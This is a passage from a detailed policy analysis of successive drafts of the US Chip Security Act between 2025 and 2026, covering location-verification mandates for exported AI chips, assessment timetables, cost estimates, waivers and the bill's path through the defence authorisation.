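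That last item is the hardest and probably the most useful, because almost any security mechanism fails against somebody with enough money. The important measure for export control is how much it costs per chip to defeat the mechanism. Suppose engineers spend $2 million finding a flaw that lets them fake a chip's answers, and using the flaw then costs $50 a chip. A smuggler with 40 chips would pay about $50,000 per chip, but one with 40,000 would pay only $100. If the only way to beat the mechanism were instead to extract a secret key from each chip in a laboratory, at $10,000 a chip, the small smuggler would pay less and the large one would pay 100 times as much. A mechanism with a known weakness may still be worth requiring if the weakness is expensive to exploit on every chip.

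Officials can't learn how much it costs to defeat a mechanism from documents and interviews. They would have to pay skilled people to attack real chips, then estimate how much cheaper the attacks would become once criminals had practised. They would have to do this for several methods within a year. The bill also doesn't set a standard for passing. A sensible standard would be that defeating the mechanism costs more than a smuggler earns from the chip, but the Secretary could judge a mechanism "appropriate" on other grounds.

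Oddly, the bill applied this test to the mechanisms it postponed but not to location verification, which it required. The Secretary could have examined location verification as an "other method" but didn't have to, and the results could have come six months after the requirement began.

The study itself also drew opposition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes government "backdoors" in encryption, objected to the clause on changing how illegally acquired chips work. It argued that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely, and that hackers might learn to use it against hospitals or infrastructure. This overstates the clause, which only requires the Secretary to examine whether such methods are feasible. But opponents had good reason to fight at the study stage, because under the bill the Secretary could make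 an "appropriate" mechanism compulsory without another vote in Congress. The group also pointed out that RAND, a research organisation, had already proposed chips that stop working properly unless the user renews a licence.

Critics often compared the bill with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in means of government access. An AT&T researcher revealed a serious design flaw in it in 1994, and the Center says that only one commercial phone ever used it. Location checks don't hand over encryption keys, so the comparison is a stronger argument against a kill switch than against location checks. The Clipper chip is still a good argument for letting outsiders attack a mechanism before the law requires it, because one outside researcher took about a year to find a flaw that the government's assurances had not covered.

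### The July and August drafts

The sponsors revised the bill over the summer. A draft substitute for the *Chip Security Act*, dated 15 July 2025, marks the proposed changes on the original text. A clean draft of 29 August, written as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), keeps nearly all of them and tidies the wording. The table gives the latest dates under each version, assuming it became law on 1 January 2027.

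| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Drafts of July and August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification required | 30 June 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Report to Congress on the assessment | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Assessment finished | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| First annual review of new mechanisms | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |
| Further mechanisms required | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2031 |

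The deadline for the location requirement moved from 180 days to one year. The techniques still had to be feasible on the date of enactment, and nobody had to run a trial in the meantime, so the extra six months were for writing rules and complying rather than gathering evidence. At Epoch AI's median estimate of the 2025 smuggling rate, smugglers would move about 240,000 H100-equivalents to China in six months, though a mandate would stop only some of that smuggling.

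A wider definition of "chip security mechanism" did more to reduce the risk. In May the sponsors were thinking mainly of the chip itself. The summary in *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), a press release from the Democrats on the House's China committee, describes the requirement as chips having "the ability to identify their location" before export. The introduced bill required exporters to have chips "outfitted with" a mechanism, which is an awkward way to describe a visit from an inspector, even though the definition included an unexplained "physical security mechanism". The July draft changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and listed four kinds of mechanism that would count:

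- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
- other means of showing a chip's location "with significant confidence".

Companies already carry out inspections, so at least one listed mechanism was feasible without new technology. An exporter who couldn't get pings to work in Indonesia could send auditors instead. This makes the mandate much less likely to require something that isn't yet technically feasible, but it also allows a method that smugglers have allegedly fooled with replica servers. The August draft weakened the link to actual checking slightly further by calling for a mechanism that "permits" location verification, where the May bill had called for mechanisms that "implement" it.

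Only companies headquartered in the United States, or their subsidiaries, could use certification, the drafts' term for a company's signed statement. The Secretary would also have to determine that the company verifiably kept continuous and secure control of the chips. These conditions would suit a large American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia. They would exclude foreign shell companies whose signed statements are worthless. A fake American company like the one in the Florida case could meet the headquarters requirement, but it would still need the Secretary's determination.

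The drafts also retreat from hardware requirements. Under the August text, nothing "may be construed as requiring the Secretary to" mandate on-chip location hardware, kill switches, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This wording means that the Secretary doesn't have to require such features, but it isn't a ban, although CSIS describes the bill as prohibiting features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process.

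The study no longer covered the two most controversial topics, workload verification and changing illegally acquired chips. It still covered methods to prevent tampering and the cost of defeating each method at scale, and the Secretary could still examine anything else. The drafters added "scalability" to the qualities the Secretary had to examine and required "robust consultation with the public". Both additions are improvements, but they applied only to later enhancements, so the Secretary still did not have to examine the scalability of the location check that everybody would need first.

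### Faults in the drafting

Doubling the time for the assessment created a mistake. Both drafts give the Secretary two years to complete it, but the report to Congress "on the results of the assessment" is still due after one year. On the dates in the table, the Secretary would have to report the results on 1 January 2028, even though the assessment could legally continue until 1 January 2029.

Both deadlines were one year in the May bill, so somebody probably changed one and forgot the other. The Secretary could satisfy both clauses by finishing everything in one year, which would make the second year pointless, or could send Congress an interim report with few results and cite the two-year clause. The drafts attach no consequence to either choice. The deadline for requiring enhancements still runs from the end of the assessment, so companies might not know whether to prepare for a requirement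 by 2030 or by 2031.

The drafts are also inconsistent about whether enhancements are voluntary. The May bill directed the Secretary to develop "requirements" for any additional mechanism worth having. The drafts changed this to "incentives", such as faster export licences for chips with better security. But a few paragraphs later, both still direct the Secretary to require enhancements within two years of the assessment. This leaves it unclear whether a company would be rewarded for adopting a new mechanism or barred from exporting chips without it.

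The annual reviews changed in a more helpful way. The August draft would have required the Secretary to consider each year whether new mechanisms should be added to, or replace, those required for location verification. Earlier versions mention only the secondary or enhanced mechanisms. The change may be accidental, because the August draft cites the same subsection number as before, which refers to different text after renumbering.

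Both drafts also introduced a waiver. The Secretary would compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year and could respond with a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. If large volumes of foreign chips still undermined the bill's goals, the Secretary could waive any of the bill's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver would require substantial evidence about foreign competition, so a finding that location checks raised thousands of false alarms wouldn't justify one unless foreign chips were also a problem.

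The August draft was unfinished. The date of the comparison with foreign chips was a bracketed "??", and a drafter's note beside a clause about records read, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The question was reasonable, given the gaps in BIS's own export records.

### The proposal to let NIST go first

The trade associations called for a technical review in a letter to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 July, six days after the date on the first draft. The seven signatories included the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association. They objected that nobody had validated location verification on a global scale, tested it against hostile users or shown that it was reliable and secure. In their view, demonstrations under controlled conditions could not show how it would work across tens of millions of chips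 and servers around the world, some of them in data centres with no internet connection. They also warned that rushing could harm the chips' performance, create security weaknesses and make customers lose trust in American companies.

The associations wanted Congress to start by giving export-enforcement agencies more resources. Under their proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards for the government, would lead a review of feasibility and standards with help from industry and academics. They wanted Congress to consider requiring a technology only as a last resort, after it had proved secure and scalable in real-world tests.

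After July, CSIS made a similar proposal, recommending an independent NIST review "before mandating chip-level controls", partly to separate credible technologies from start-ups' unproven sales claims. It also favoured voluntary verification, with easier access to American chips for customers who took part. CSIS still criticised the introduced bill's six-month deadline, even though the July draft had proposed a year. This is understandable, because the introduced bill remained the official text.

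A NIST review would draw on the agency's experience evaluating security technologies. A published standard would give exporters a definition of what a reliable location check has to achieve, which none of the 2025 texts did, and would reduce the risk that each chip maker builds its own incompatible system. However, NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the Secretary could have asked it to do the bill's assessment anyway. The main disagreement was over whether to require location checks before or after the study.

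CSIS wanted a review before a mandate, which Congress could arrange by passing a law with a study-first provision. The associations went further and wanted the review and testing finished before Congress passed any technology requirement. A favourable review would then have no legal effect until both chambers agreed on a new bill. That could easily take longer than the study, since Congress has had the Chip Security Act for 19 months without passing it.

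The associations also gave no deadline for the review, no standard of success and no promise to support a requirement if NIST found that the technology worked. Their demand for proof was reasonable for a system that could interrupt billions of dollars of lawful trade. But without a deadline or a standard, the companies that would have to comply, which would also help run the review, could keep asking for more tests.

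Some of the objections would remain even after a favourable review. CSIS says that in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could be used to track users or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. NIST can test whether a location check is secure, but a foreign government could still reject its findings. If lost sales are the main cost of the bill, the sponsors' annual comparison with foreign chips was more relevant than a technical study.

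### The supporters' reply

Supporters argued against waiting, saying that the technology existed and smuggling was already happening. Foster told Reuters that smuggling was not "an imaginary future problem". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, also said the technology already existed. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, was more cautious and called location verification "one creative solution we should explore", but ten days later he helped introduce a bill that required it.

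Supporters also expected less precise tracking than critics assumed. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that tracking would show roughly which country a chip was in. He said BIS had "no idea" which chips to investigate once they were abroad, so even a rough check would help. If officials used the check only to narrow their search, an honest company with a poor connection would face a question rather than a penalty. But the bill did not limit BIS to this use. It let the Secretary decide how to verify a chip's location and did not specify what should happen to a customer whose chips failed the check.

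The Center for AI Safety answered the trade associations by calling further study "a delay tactic". It argued that modern GPUs can already prove their identity and condition to a distant computer, a feature Nvidia sells to customers for protecting confidential data. It said location checks would extend this feature through a software update and so introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. This is a good answer to the fear that chips would be redesigned with a hidden switch. It is a less complete answer on security as a whole, because software updates can also introduce vulnerabilities, and it doesn't include the missing error rates.

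It is hard to know whether the associations were stalling, but a company that asks for a study because it wants delay can still be right that nobody has done one. The associations and the supporters were also addressing different questions. Nvidia's ability to build a location check is strong evidence of feasibility, but *p* is the chance that the mechanism works at the scale and cost a mandate needs, and the sponsors offered little evidence on that in 2025.

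Location checks had some political support from the administration. According to the website Legis1, the administration recommended location verification for advanced AI chips in July 2025, and Foster welcomed the recommendation as closely aligned with the bill. But the administration had not formally endorsed the bill.

### What happened in the 2026 defence bill

Huizenga wrote the August draft to fit into the House version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 (Rules Committee Print 119–8). In *House Report 119-255* (2025), dated 9 September, the House Rules Committee limited floor amendments to a printed list. The House Republican Cloakroom's summary of the floor amendments, *H.R. 3838*, includes two from Huizenga, one on defence spending by NATO members and one on China's purchases of foreign ports, but not his chip draft.

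Another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, got further. It would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill, but the House did not. Microsoft supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. By December, people familiar with the negotiations expected the final text to leave it out, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

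Trump signed the defence bill on 18 December 2025, after the House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate passed it 77 to 20, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The Chip Security Act did not become law with it.

If it had, the deadline would have depended on the version. The May bill would have required the Secretary to mandate location verification by 16 June 2026, when Nvidia's software was still optional. The August draft would have set the deadline at 18 December 2026, less than three weeks after Nvidia announced that it would make its tool compulsory for many foreign customers. One year therefore looks like a realistic deadline for Nvidia to get the software into use, though a legal deadline might also have made it move sooner. Neither version would have produced public evidence on false alarms before the requirement began.

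On 20 March 2026, after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, the bill's sponsors, Cotton and Huizenga, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Cotton's office (*Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026), they asked him to start implementing some of the bill's measures against diversion while it was still a proposal.

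## The Chip Security Act in 2026: an assessment before the requirement

The Chip Security Act first put an assessment ahead of its main requirement in June 2026, thirteen months after its sponsors introduced it. Exporters would still have to secure their chips within a year of enactment, as in the drafts of summer 2025 and the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. The assessment takes up time that the earlier texts left for writing rules, so on paper it adds almost no delay. Its weakness is vague wording about what happens to the requirement if the Secretary reports late or finds that nothing works.

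### The committee's version of March 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its substitute by 42 votes to 0, according to the U.S. Congress record of the bill. The unanimous vote is a little surprising, because the Semiconductor Industry Association had attacked the proposal three weeks before. One reason may be that the sponsors had made concessions. In the committee's announcement, Huizenga credited "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration.

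The March text, whose main clauses Rehman quotes, keeps the one-year deadline and the choice of several mechanisms from the summer 2025 drafts, but it changes what exporters would have to show. The earlier drafts called for location verification, while the March text calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. Existing technology can meet the new test more easily, because a ping can often prove that a chip in Malaysia isn't in China without showing which Malaysian city it is in. The new test would also miss more unauthorized transfers. If a licensed buyer in Kuala Lumpur sold a chip to an unlicensed one across town, the chip would pass because it hadn't gone to a forbidden country.

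The Secretary must impose the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. A Secretary who thought pings were impracticable for older chips could rely on inspectors for those chips instead. This discretion gives exporters some protection from a premature mandate, but the Secretary could decide what is practicable without first publishing a study or even a reason.

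The March version seems not to have required an assessment first. Its main clause refers to practicability, while the June text refers to a report's recommendations. The only assessment in the clauses Rehman quotes is due two years after enactment, a year after the requirement begins.

Apart from the long deadlines, Rehman objects mainly to the word "periodic". The bill lists periodic on-site audits as one acceptable mechanism, but she argues that inspectors must come at random or at very short notice, because the owner could otherwise move incriminating equipment before they arrive. The alleged replica servers in the Supermicro case support her argument. However, the listed mechanisms are only examples, so the Secretary could insist on surprise visits. An assessment comparing announced and unannounced inspections would be cheap and need no new technology.

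### What the bill would cost the government

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of the March substitute in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff to finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress, including one on how effective the mechanisms are. At an average of $240,000 each per year, the staff would cost $12 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2031. BIS would get the money only if Congress appropriated it separately.

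Twelve million dollars is very little for a system meant to protect billions of dollars' worth of chips, and it is probably too little to investigate many alarms. In the earlier example of a million chips and a 5 per cent failure rate, 50,000 chips would need explaining, so each of the ten staff would have 5,000 to deal with on top of the regulations and reports. This is only a warning about scale, because BIS has other staff and one visit can clear thousands of chips.

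CBO also found that the bill's cost to private companies would fall below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such a cost as significant. The estimate excludes the bill's largest private costs, including those of pings and inspections, so it isn't evidence that chip security is cheap. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence that BIS may refuse, and CBO doesn't count a new condition on such a licence as a mandate. It counted only the cost to companies that need no licence but would have to answer the government's requests for information.

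CBO published its figures on 1 May 2026, before the June amendment added an assessment in the first seven months. If all ten staff worked only on the assessment for those seven months, they would cost about $1.4 million. That could pay for interviews, a review of existing studies and perhaps a small trial. It would cover little of the cost if BIS also had to hire engineers to attack several kinds of chip.

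### The June timetable

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, moved the study to the front. His amendment, dated 28 June, would add the chip measure to the House's defence bill. If it became law on 1 January 2027, these would be its deadlines for the first year:

1. On 1 January 2027, the Secretary must start the assessment, consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the public.
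2. By 30 July, day 210, the Secretary must report the results to two House committees and one Senate committee.
3. By 28 September, day 270, the Secretary must publish a proposed rule.
4. By 1 January 2028, the Secretary must issue the final rule and put the requirement into force.

This leaves 60 days between the report and the proposed rule. Officials could hardly wait for the finished report before drafting the rule, and the amendment isn't designed that way, because the report must already identify the mechanisms that the Secretary "plans to propose". In practice the same people would write both documents together. This saves time, but it gives them a reason to conclude that the mechanisms they are already drafting rules for are the right ones.

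Congress would have the same 60 days to object, including August, when members are usually away. It has no formal role at that stage, so the Secretary can proceed without a vote. A committee that disliked the recommendations would have to persuade the Secretary or get another law passed.

In the 95 days between the proposed rule and the final one, the Secretary must collect and consider public comments, including on which companies the rule covers and how they should share information securely. The proposed rule also has to address countries whose laws restrict the export of data, since those laws may cover location records. If the public had 45 days to comment, officials would have 50 to read the comments, consult three other departments and publish a revised rule. They could manage that if the report had settled the main questions, but they would have no time to test a solution if the comments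 revealed a serious technical problem.

The final rule and the duty are due on the same day, so exporters are guaranteed no time between them. They would have to prepare from the proposed rule, which could still change. Nvidia could probably do this, because it already has a location tool and an inspection programme. A smaller chip maker might have to depend on inspections at first. The Secretary could issue the rule early to give more notice, but would have to shorten the study or the consultation.

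The June text's schedule is tight, but it causes no more delay than the March text unless the Secretary wants to act well before the deadlines, as Rehman hopes. The Secretary could issue a rule in the first month under the March text, whereas the June text requires the rule to follow recommendations that don't yet exist. To act early under the June text, the Secretary would have to either finish the assessment early or rely on other export-control powers.

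### What the assessment has to find out

The Secretary must identify possible mechanisms, analyse their costs, develop incentives for companies to adopt them and recommend a set. The recommended set must "effectively detect diversion and smuggling", be technically feasible and cost-effective, and preserve American technological leadership. This standard is much higher than the "feasible and appropriate" standard of May 2025. If a mechanism met all these requirements, mandating it would not be premature in the ordinary sense.

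But the Huizenga amendment doesn't specify how the Secretary should find out. The Secretary has to gather opinions from companies, academics and technical experts, and use them to ensure the mechanisms are "operationally effective, scalable" and in line with good security practice. The amendment doesn't require a trial, a published error rate or a test in the countries through which smugglers usually send chips. An official could meet every requirement in this part of the amendment with documents and meetings, without measuring anything.

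The first assessment also doesn't have to estimate how much it would cost a smuggler to defeat each mechanism at scale, which was the most demanding part of the 2025 study. The June text leaves that for a second assessment, due a year after the requirement begins. The Secretary would still have to consider how smugglers would respond before honestly judging that a mechanism would detect smuggling. But a judgement about their response is easier to write than a cost estimate and harder for outsiders to check.

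The best available evidence would come from Nvidia, which by July 2027 could have more than half a year of data from its compulsory location tool. It is unclear whether the Secretary could demand those data for the assessment. The amendment lets the Secretary require chip companies to supply information for a record of where exported chips are, including essential information about the chip security mechanisms, but that power is in the part of the text on the requirement. For the assessment, the text provides only for "soliciting input".

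A Secretary could get around this by arguing that the record helps carry out the requirement and that nothing prevents officials from also using it in the study. Adding one sentence to the bill to give the Secretary access to test results and failure rates during the first 210 days would make that argument unnecessary, and would improve the evidence more than another round of consultation.

The assessment covers whether someone has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip, while the requirement covers only diversion to a destination of concern. The assessment could therefore examine Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. But if the Secretary found a good way to detect illegal remote access, the main clause still wouldn't require exporters to use it.

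### If the report is late or recommends nothing

All the deadlines in the first year run from enactment. If the Secretary sent the report on day 265, the proposed rule would still be due five days later. The usual complaint against studying first is that a late study delays the mandate, and these fixed deadlines prevent that from happening automatically. But a slow assessment would leave less time for public comments or for Congress, and the text doesn't bar the Secretary from proposing a rule before the report is ready.

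The Act links the requirement to the report in a single phrase, which says that the Secretary must impose the requirement "to the extent consistent with the recommendations submitted" to Congress. If the Secretary has submitted no recommendations by 1 January 2028, supporters of the mandate could argue that the requirement applies in full because there is nothing for it to be inconsistent with. Exporters could argue that it does not apply at all because the recommendations define its extent. Both readings are plausible, though Congress would presumably not want the Secretary to be able to block the requirement by failing to submit a report.

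A stricter study-first provision would forbid the Secretary to issue any rule until some time after the report. The exporters' position would then be clear, but the Secretary could block the mandate by never finishing the report. The June text avoids giving an official such an obvious veto, but it leaves everyone unsure what a missing report means. A better provision would set a default for that case. For example, inspections alone could become compulsory after a year if the Secretary hadn't reported, since they don't depend on any technical finding.

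The amendment has no instructions for a report that recommends no mechanisms. It directs the Secretary to assess the options in order to "recommend a set" of mechanisms, so an empty recommendation might itself break the law. But the set has to be effective, feasible and cost-effective, and if the Secretary concluded that no set met all these conditions, recommending one anyway would be dishonest. If the report recommended nothing, the natural reading of the link between the requirement and the recommendations would leave little or nothing of the requirement, because any mechanism would go beyond the recommendations.

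The Secretary is unlikely to conclude on technical grounds that no combination of inspections, signed statements and pings is worth using, since companies already inspect their customers. A Secretary who wanted to avoid a mandate could instead recommend signed statements wherever the text allows them and find everything else too expensive. The mandate would then take effect on time but require very little of the companies it covered.

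The 2025 drafts accepted signed statements only from companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. The June amendment also accepts them from any "entity determined by the Secretary to be reliable". But the condition about keeping the chips under continuous and secure control still mentions only American companies, so it isn't clear whether a foreign company deemed reliable would have to meet it, or be able to.

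The text also sets no second deadline for mechanisms that need more time. If the Secretary learned in July 2027 that pings would be reliable by the end of 2028, it would be sensible to require inspections first and pings a year later. A conditional deadline would explicitly allow this. Under the current text, the Secretary would have to write the later date into the recommendations and argue that "extent" covers timing as well as scope. The argument has some support because the report must include a "roadmap for the timely implementation" of the mechanisms.

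### How far the recommendations bind the Secretary

The assessment's recommendations limit what the Secretary *must* require of exporters, but they do much less to limit what the Secretary *may* require. The amendment preserves all the Secretary's other powers under export-control law, so a Secretary who wanted pings on every chip could try to impose them under those powers, even if the report had recommended inspections.

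The Secretary assesses the technology, writes the recommendations and issues the rule. Legally, the phrase therefore binds the Secretary to the Secretary's own opinion. An independent body might reach a conclusion that the Secretary disliked but had to follow.

The June text still requires the Secretary to commit to a position on what is "practicable" five months before the final deadline, in a report that is unclassified apart from an optional classified annex. The March text let the Secretary decide what the word meant when issuing the rule. If the report found that a fifth of honest customers in Thailand failed the ping test and the rule then required pings there, companies and members of Congress could point to the contradiction. A court might not be able to act on it, because the amendment applies export-control law's special procedures, which restrict court review.

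The link also has a drafting fault. It refers to the recommendations in the report to Congress, but the clause describing that report uses the word "recommendations" only once, for possible changes that would make export rules more flexible. The Secretary's recommended set of mechanisms appears in an earlier clause and reaches Congress as part of "the results of the assessment". The drafters clearly meant the set of mechanisms, and most readers would take it that way. But so much depends on the phrase that it would be worth adding two words to specify which recommendations it means.

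### Only techniques that are feasible at enactment

The June text keeps the condition that the Secretary must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". In May 2025 this was a rough safeguard for a mandate with no study, but it looks out of place beside a 210-day assessment. If the law were enacted on 1 January 2027 and engineers found a reliable way to locate older chips that March, the assessment could describe the method, but the Secretary couldn't use the main requirement to make exporters adopt it.

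The assessment would still be useful because somebody has to establish which techniques were feasible on 1 January, and that may take months. The Secretary also has to compare costs and choose between techniques that all qualify. A ping system that was feasible but crude at enactment could presumably use better landmarks or software a year later without becoming a new technique, though it is unclear how much improvement the text allows.

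For new methods, the study is mainly preparation. The report must identify research that could make mechanisms more robust, and the law's second stage could then use that research. The condition also has an advantage: it stops the Secretary from basing a mandate on a start-up's promise that its product will be ready by the deadline.

Still, the drafters could keep that advantage by having feasibility judged as of the report's date. Exporters would still not have to invent anything, and the Secretary would have evidence about the technology as it stood five months before the requirement. Under the current clause, the Secretary can use less of the assessment in the first rule if it finds more improvements.

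### Enhancements and the change from "shall" to "may"

The second stage starts after the main requirement. On the same assumed dates, the Secretary must assess possible enhancements by 1 January 2029 and repeat the assessment every year for three years, until 2032, with a report to Congress due each time. This corrects the mistake in the 2025 drafts, which set the report's deadline a year before that of the assessment it described.

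These assessments are more rigorous than the first and repeat most of the 2025 study, including the estimate of what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. The order is odd, because the exporters' basic duty starts after a fairly loose assessment, while the optional improvements get the strict one.

The second stage does correct another weakness of the 2025 bill, which did not require anyone to assess how well the basic mechanisms were working. The enhancements must improve the mechanisms already in use, and the purposes of the assessment include orderly implementation and responding to industry feedback. By the first deadline, the Secretary would have a year of experience to draw on. If pings had raised thousands of false alarms, the Secretary would have an opportunity to report them. But the assessment covers what to add or improve, and no clause requires the Secretary to consider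 dropping a mechanism that has failed.

The 2025 texts directed the Secretary to require any further mechanism the assessment showed to be appropriate. Rehman points out that the March substitute changed "shall" to "may", and the June text keeps the change. The Secretary could now conclude that an enhancement was effective, affordable and appropriate, and still decide not to require it. The change also settles the 2025 drafts' confusion between incentives and requirements, because a Secretary who identifies a useful enhancement must develop incentives for it but need not require it.

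Rehman calculates that, in the worst case, companies might not have to install better mechanisms until about four years after enactment, with two years for the assessment and two more for the rule. With "may" in the text, they might never have to. The change to "may" removes nearly all risk that the law itself would force a premature enhancement, but it leaves Congress with no assurance that a successful study will lead to a requirement.

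The Secretary may require an enhancement "not later than two years" after completing each assessment. There are four assessments, so the last window would close at the start of 2034 if the Secretary kept to the timetable. After that, the Secretary would need other powers to add mechanisms, even though the technology will presumably still be changing.

### The waiver and the hardware clause

The June text has a waiver, but it is a poor remedy for a mechanism that doesn't work. The Secretary may suspend any requirement only after reaching three conclusions:

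- carrying out the mechanisms puts an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- it is inconsistent with national security interests;
- the Secretary's other export-control powers have failed to deal with problems caused by a large supply of foreign chips outside these rules.

All three conditions must be true for a waiver, so false alarms alone wouldn't justify one, just as they wouldn't have under the 2025 drafts. The Secretary would have to change the rule instead, perhaps by replacing pings with inspections.

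The Secretary must notify three congressional committees at least 30 days before using the waiver, up from seven days in the 2025 drafts, and must include a "detailed quantitative analysis". The amendment doesn't require a quantitative error rate before imposing the requirement, so the Secretary needs stronger quantitative evidence to suspend the mandate than to impose it. This may be justified, because Nvidia and other exporters would press for a waiver as soon as it became available. The 30 days give Congress time to object but probably not to pass a law. The waiver has no end date and covers "any requirements", apparently including the duty to carry out the assessments.

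Under another clause, nothing in the measure directs the Secretary to mandate a location verification mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". Like the similar clause in the August 2025 draft, it doesn't prohibit the Secretary from mandating one.

In the first stage the clause makes little difference, because a new chip design takes two to three years and the requirement starts after one year. It could matter more for enhancements, but it covers only location verification, so it wouldn't apply to stronger protection for a chip's secret key, which might need new hardware. A separate clause takes the same approach to kill switches, geofencing and anything else that might limit what a chip can do or seriously weaken its security.

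The hardware clause also affects the study. Companies often say they object to redesigning chips, and officials who read the clause as a ban might leave hardware out of the assessment. The text does not justify that omission, because its definition of a chip security mechanism still includes "hardware-enabled" ones. An assessment that compared software with hardware could show how much less security the cheaper method provides.

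### No pilot phase and no sunset clause

The June text has no pilot phase or sunset clause. The May 2025 bill also had neither, and Rehman and CBO don't mention either one in the March substitute. All the versions therefore rely on assessments and preset deadlines. If the main requirement worked badly, it would stay in force until Congress repealed it or the Secretary found grounds for the waiver.

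The Secretary could run something like a pilot anyway. The June text allows the mechanisms to vary by region and company, depending on the risk of diversion, national security and foreign policy. The first rule could require pings from large data centres in Malaysia and inspections elsewhere, and the Secretary could compare the results before extending pings to other countries. That comparison would produce much better evidence than 210 days of consultation. This approach would also keep some kind of check on every chip in the meantime, which an ordinary pilot might not.

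However, the Secretary would need to know what happened when the checks failed, and the June text is weaker on this than the March one. The March substitute requires the final rule to include a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. Under the June text, the rule "may" include that duty. Both versions allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first, so a brief network fault needn't be reported. Making the duty optional spares companies and BIS a lot of paperwork, but the reports would be the most direct public record of how often the system fails.

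A sunset clause might lead companies to put off buying a tracking system that the law would require for only a few years. But the review dates in the June text would have made one easy to add. The first assessment of enhancements is due two years after enactment and the last after five, so Congress could have let the requirement expire after six years and used the four sets of findings to decide whether to renew it.

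### The versions compared

The table compares the dated texts from May 2025 onwards. All time limits run from enactment unless the table gives another starting point.

| Version | Assessment before the main requirement? | Main requirement due | What limits it | Further mechanisms | Reports to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, May 2025 | No | 180 days | Techniques feasible and appropriate at enactment | Assess within 1 year; Secretary *shall* require appropriate ones within 2 years of assessment | Required for credible information of diversion or tampering |
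| Draft substitute, July 2025, and defence bill draft, August 2025 | No | 1 year | Same | Assess within 2 years; *shall* require, but also develop incentives | Same |
| Committee substitute, March 2026 | Apparently not | 1 year | Same, and "to the maximum extent practicable" | Assess within 2 years; *may* require | Required when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion |
| Defence bill amendment, June 2026 | Yes, report by day 210 | 1 year | Same techniques, and consistency with the recommendations | Assess within 2 years, then yearly for 3; *may* require | Optional |

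The sponsors gave exporters more protection with almost every revision. The trade associations had asked in July 2025 for a review before any technology mandate. They got one, but with a deadline and a requirement already attached and the Secretary of Commerce in charge.

### The measure's place in the 2027 defence bill

The House never adopted Huizenga's August 2025 chip draft as part of the defence bill (NDAA), and it may not have adopted his June 2026 amendment either. On 17 July, five days before the House passed its version of the bill, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to it. But *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Reuters report from November, describes Republicans as still seeking to add chip restrictions to the bill. That description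 would be odd if the House had already passed Huizenga's amendment as part of the bill in July.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that Congress was moving towards a consensus on limiting chip exports to China. On 3 December Scott approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this and needed only Scott's approval. At a Senate hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

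The final text was still unpublished on 4 December, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell which evidence provisions had survived. Faisal describes the measure as directing Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". This suggests companies could still choose inspections or something similar, but leaves open whether an assessment would come first. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said any chip leaving the country should be "tagged", which is closer to the sponsors' May 2025 idea than to anything the later drafts require.

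Rehman, writing in November while negotiations continued, based her criticism on the March substitute. If the negotiators also used that version, the Secretary would have to judge what was practicable without first reporting to Congress. If they used the June text, the details of its link to the recommendations would matter a great deal. The negotiators could have changed those details too, since they had already softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing chip-making equipment.

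If Trump signs the bill on 18 December, as he did last year, and it contains the June timetable, the Secretary must report by 16 July 2027 and the requirement must start by 18 December 2027. Under the March text, the deadline for the requirement would be the same, but no report would be due until a year after that date.

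## The AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts: expiry dates and time for allies to act

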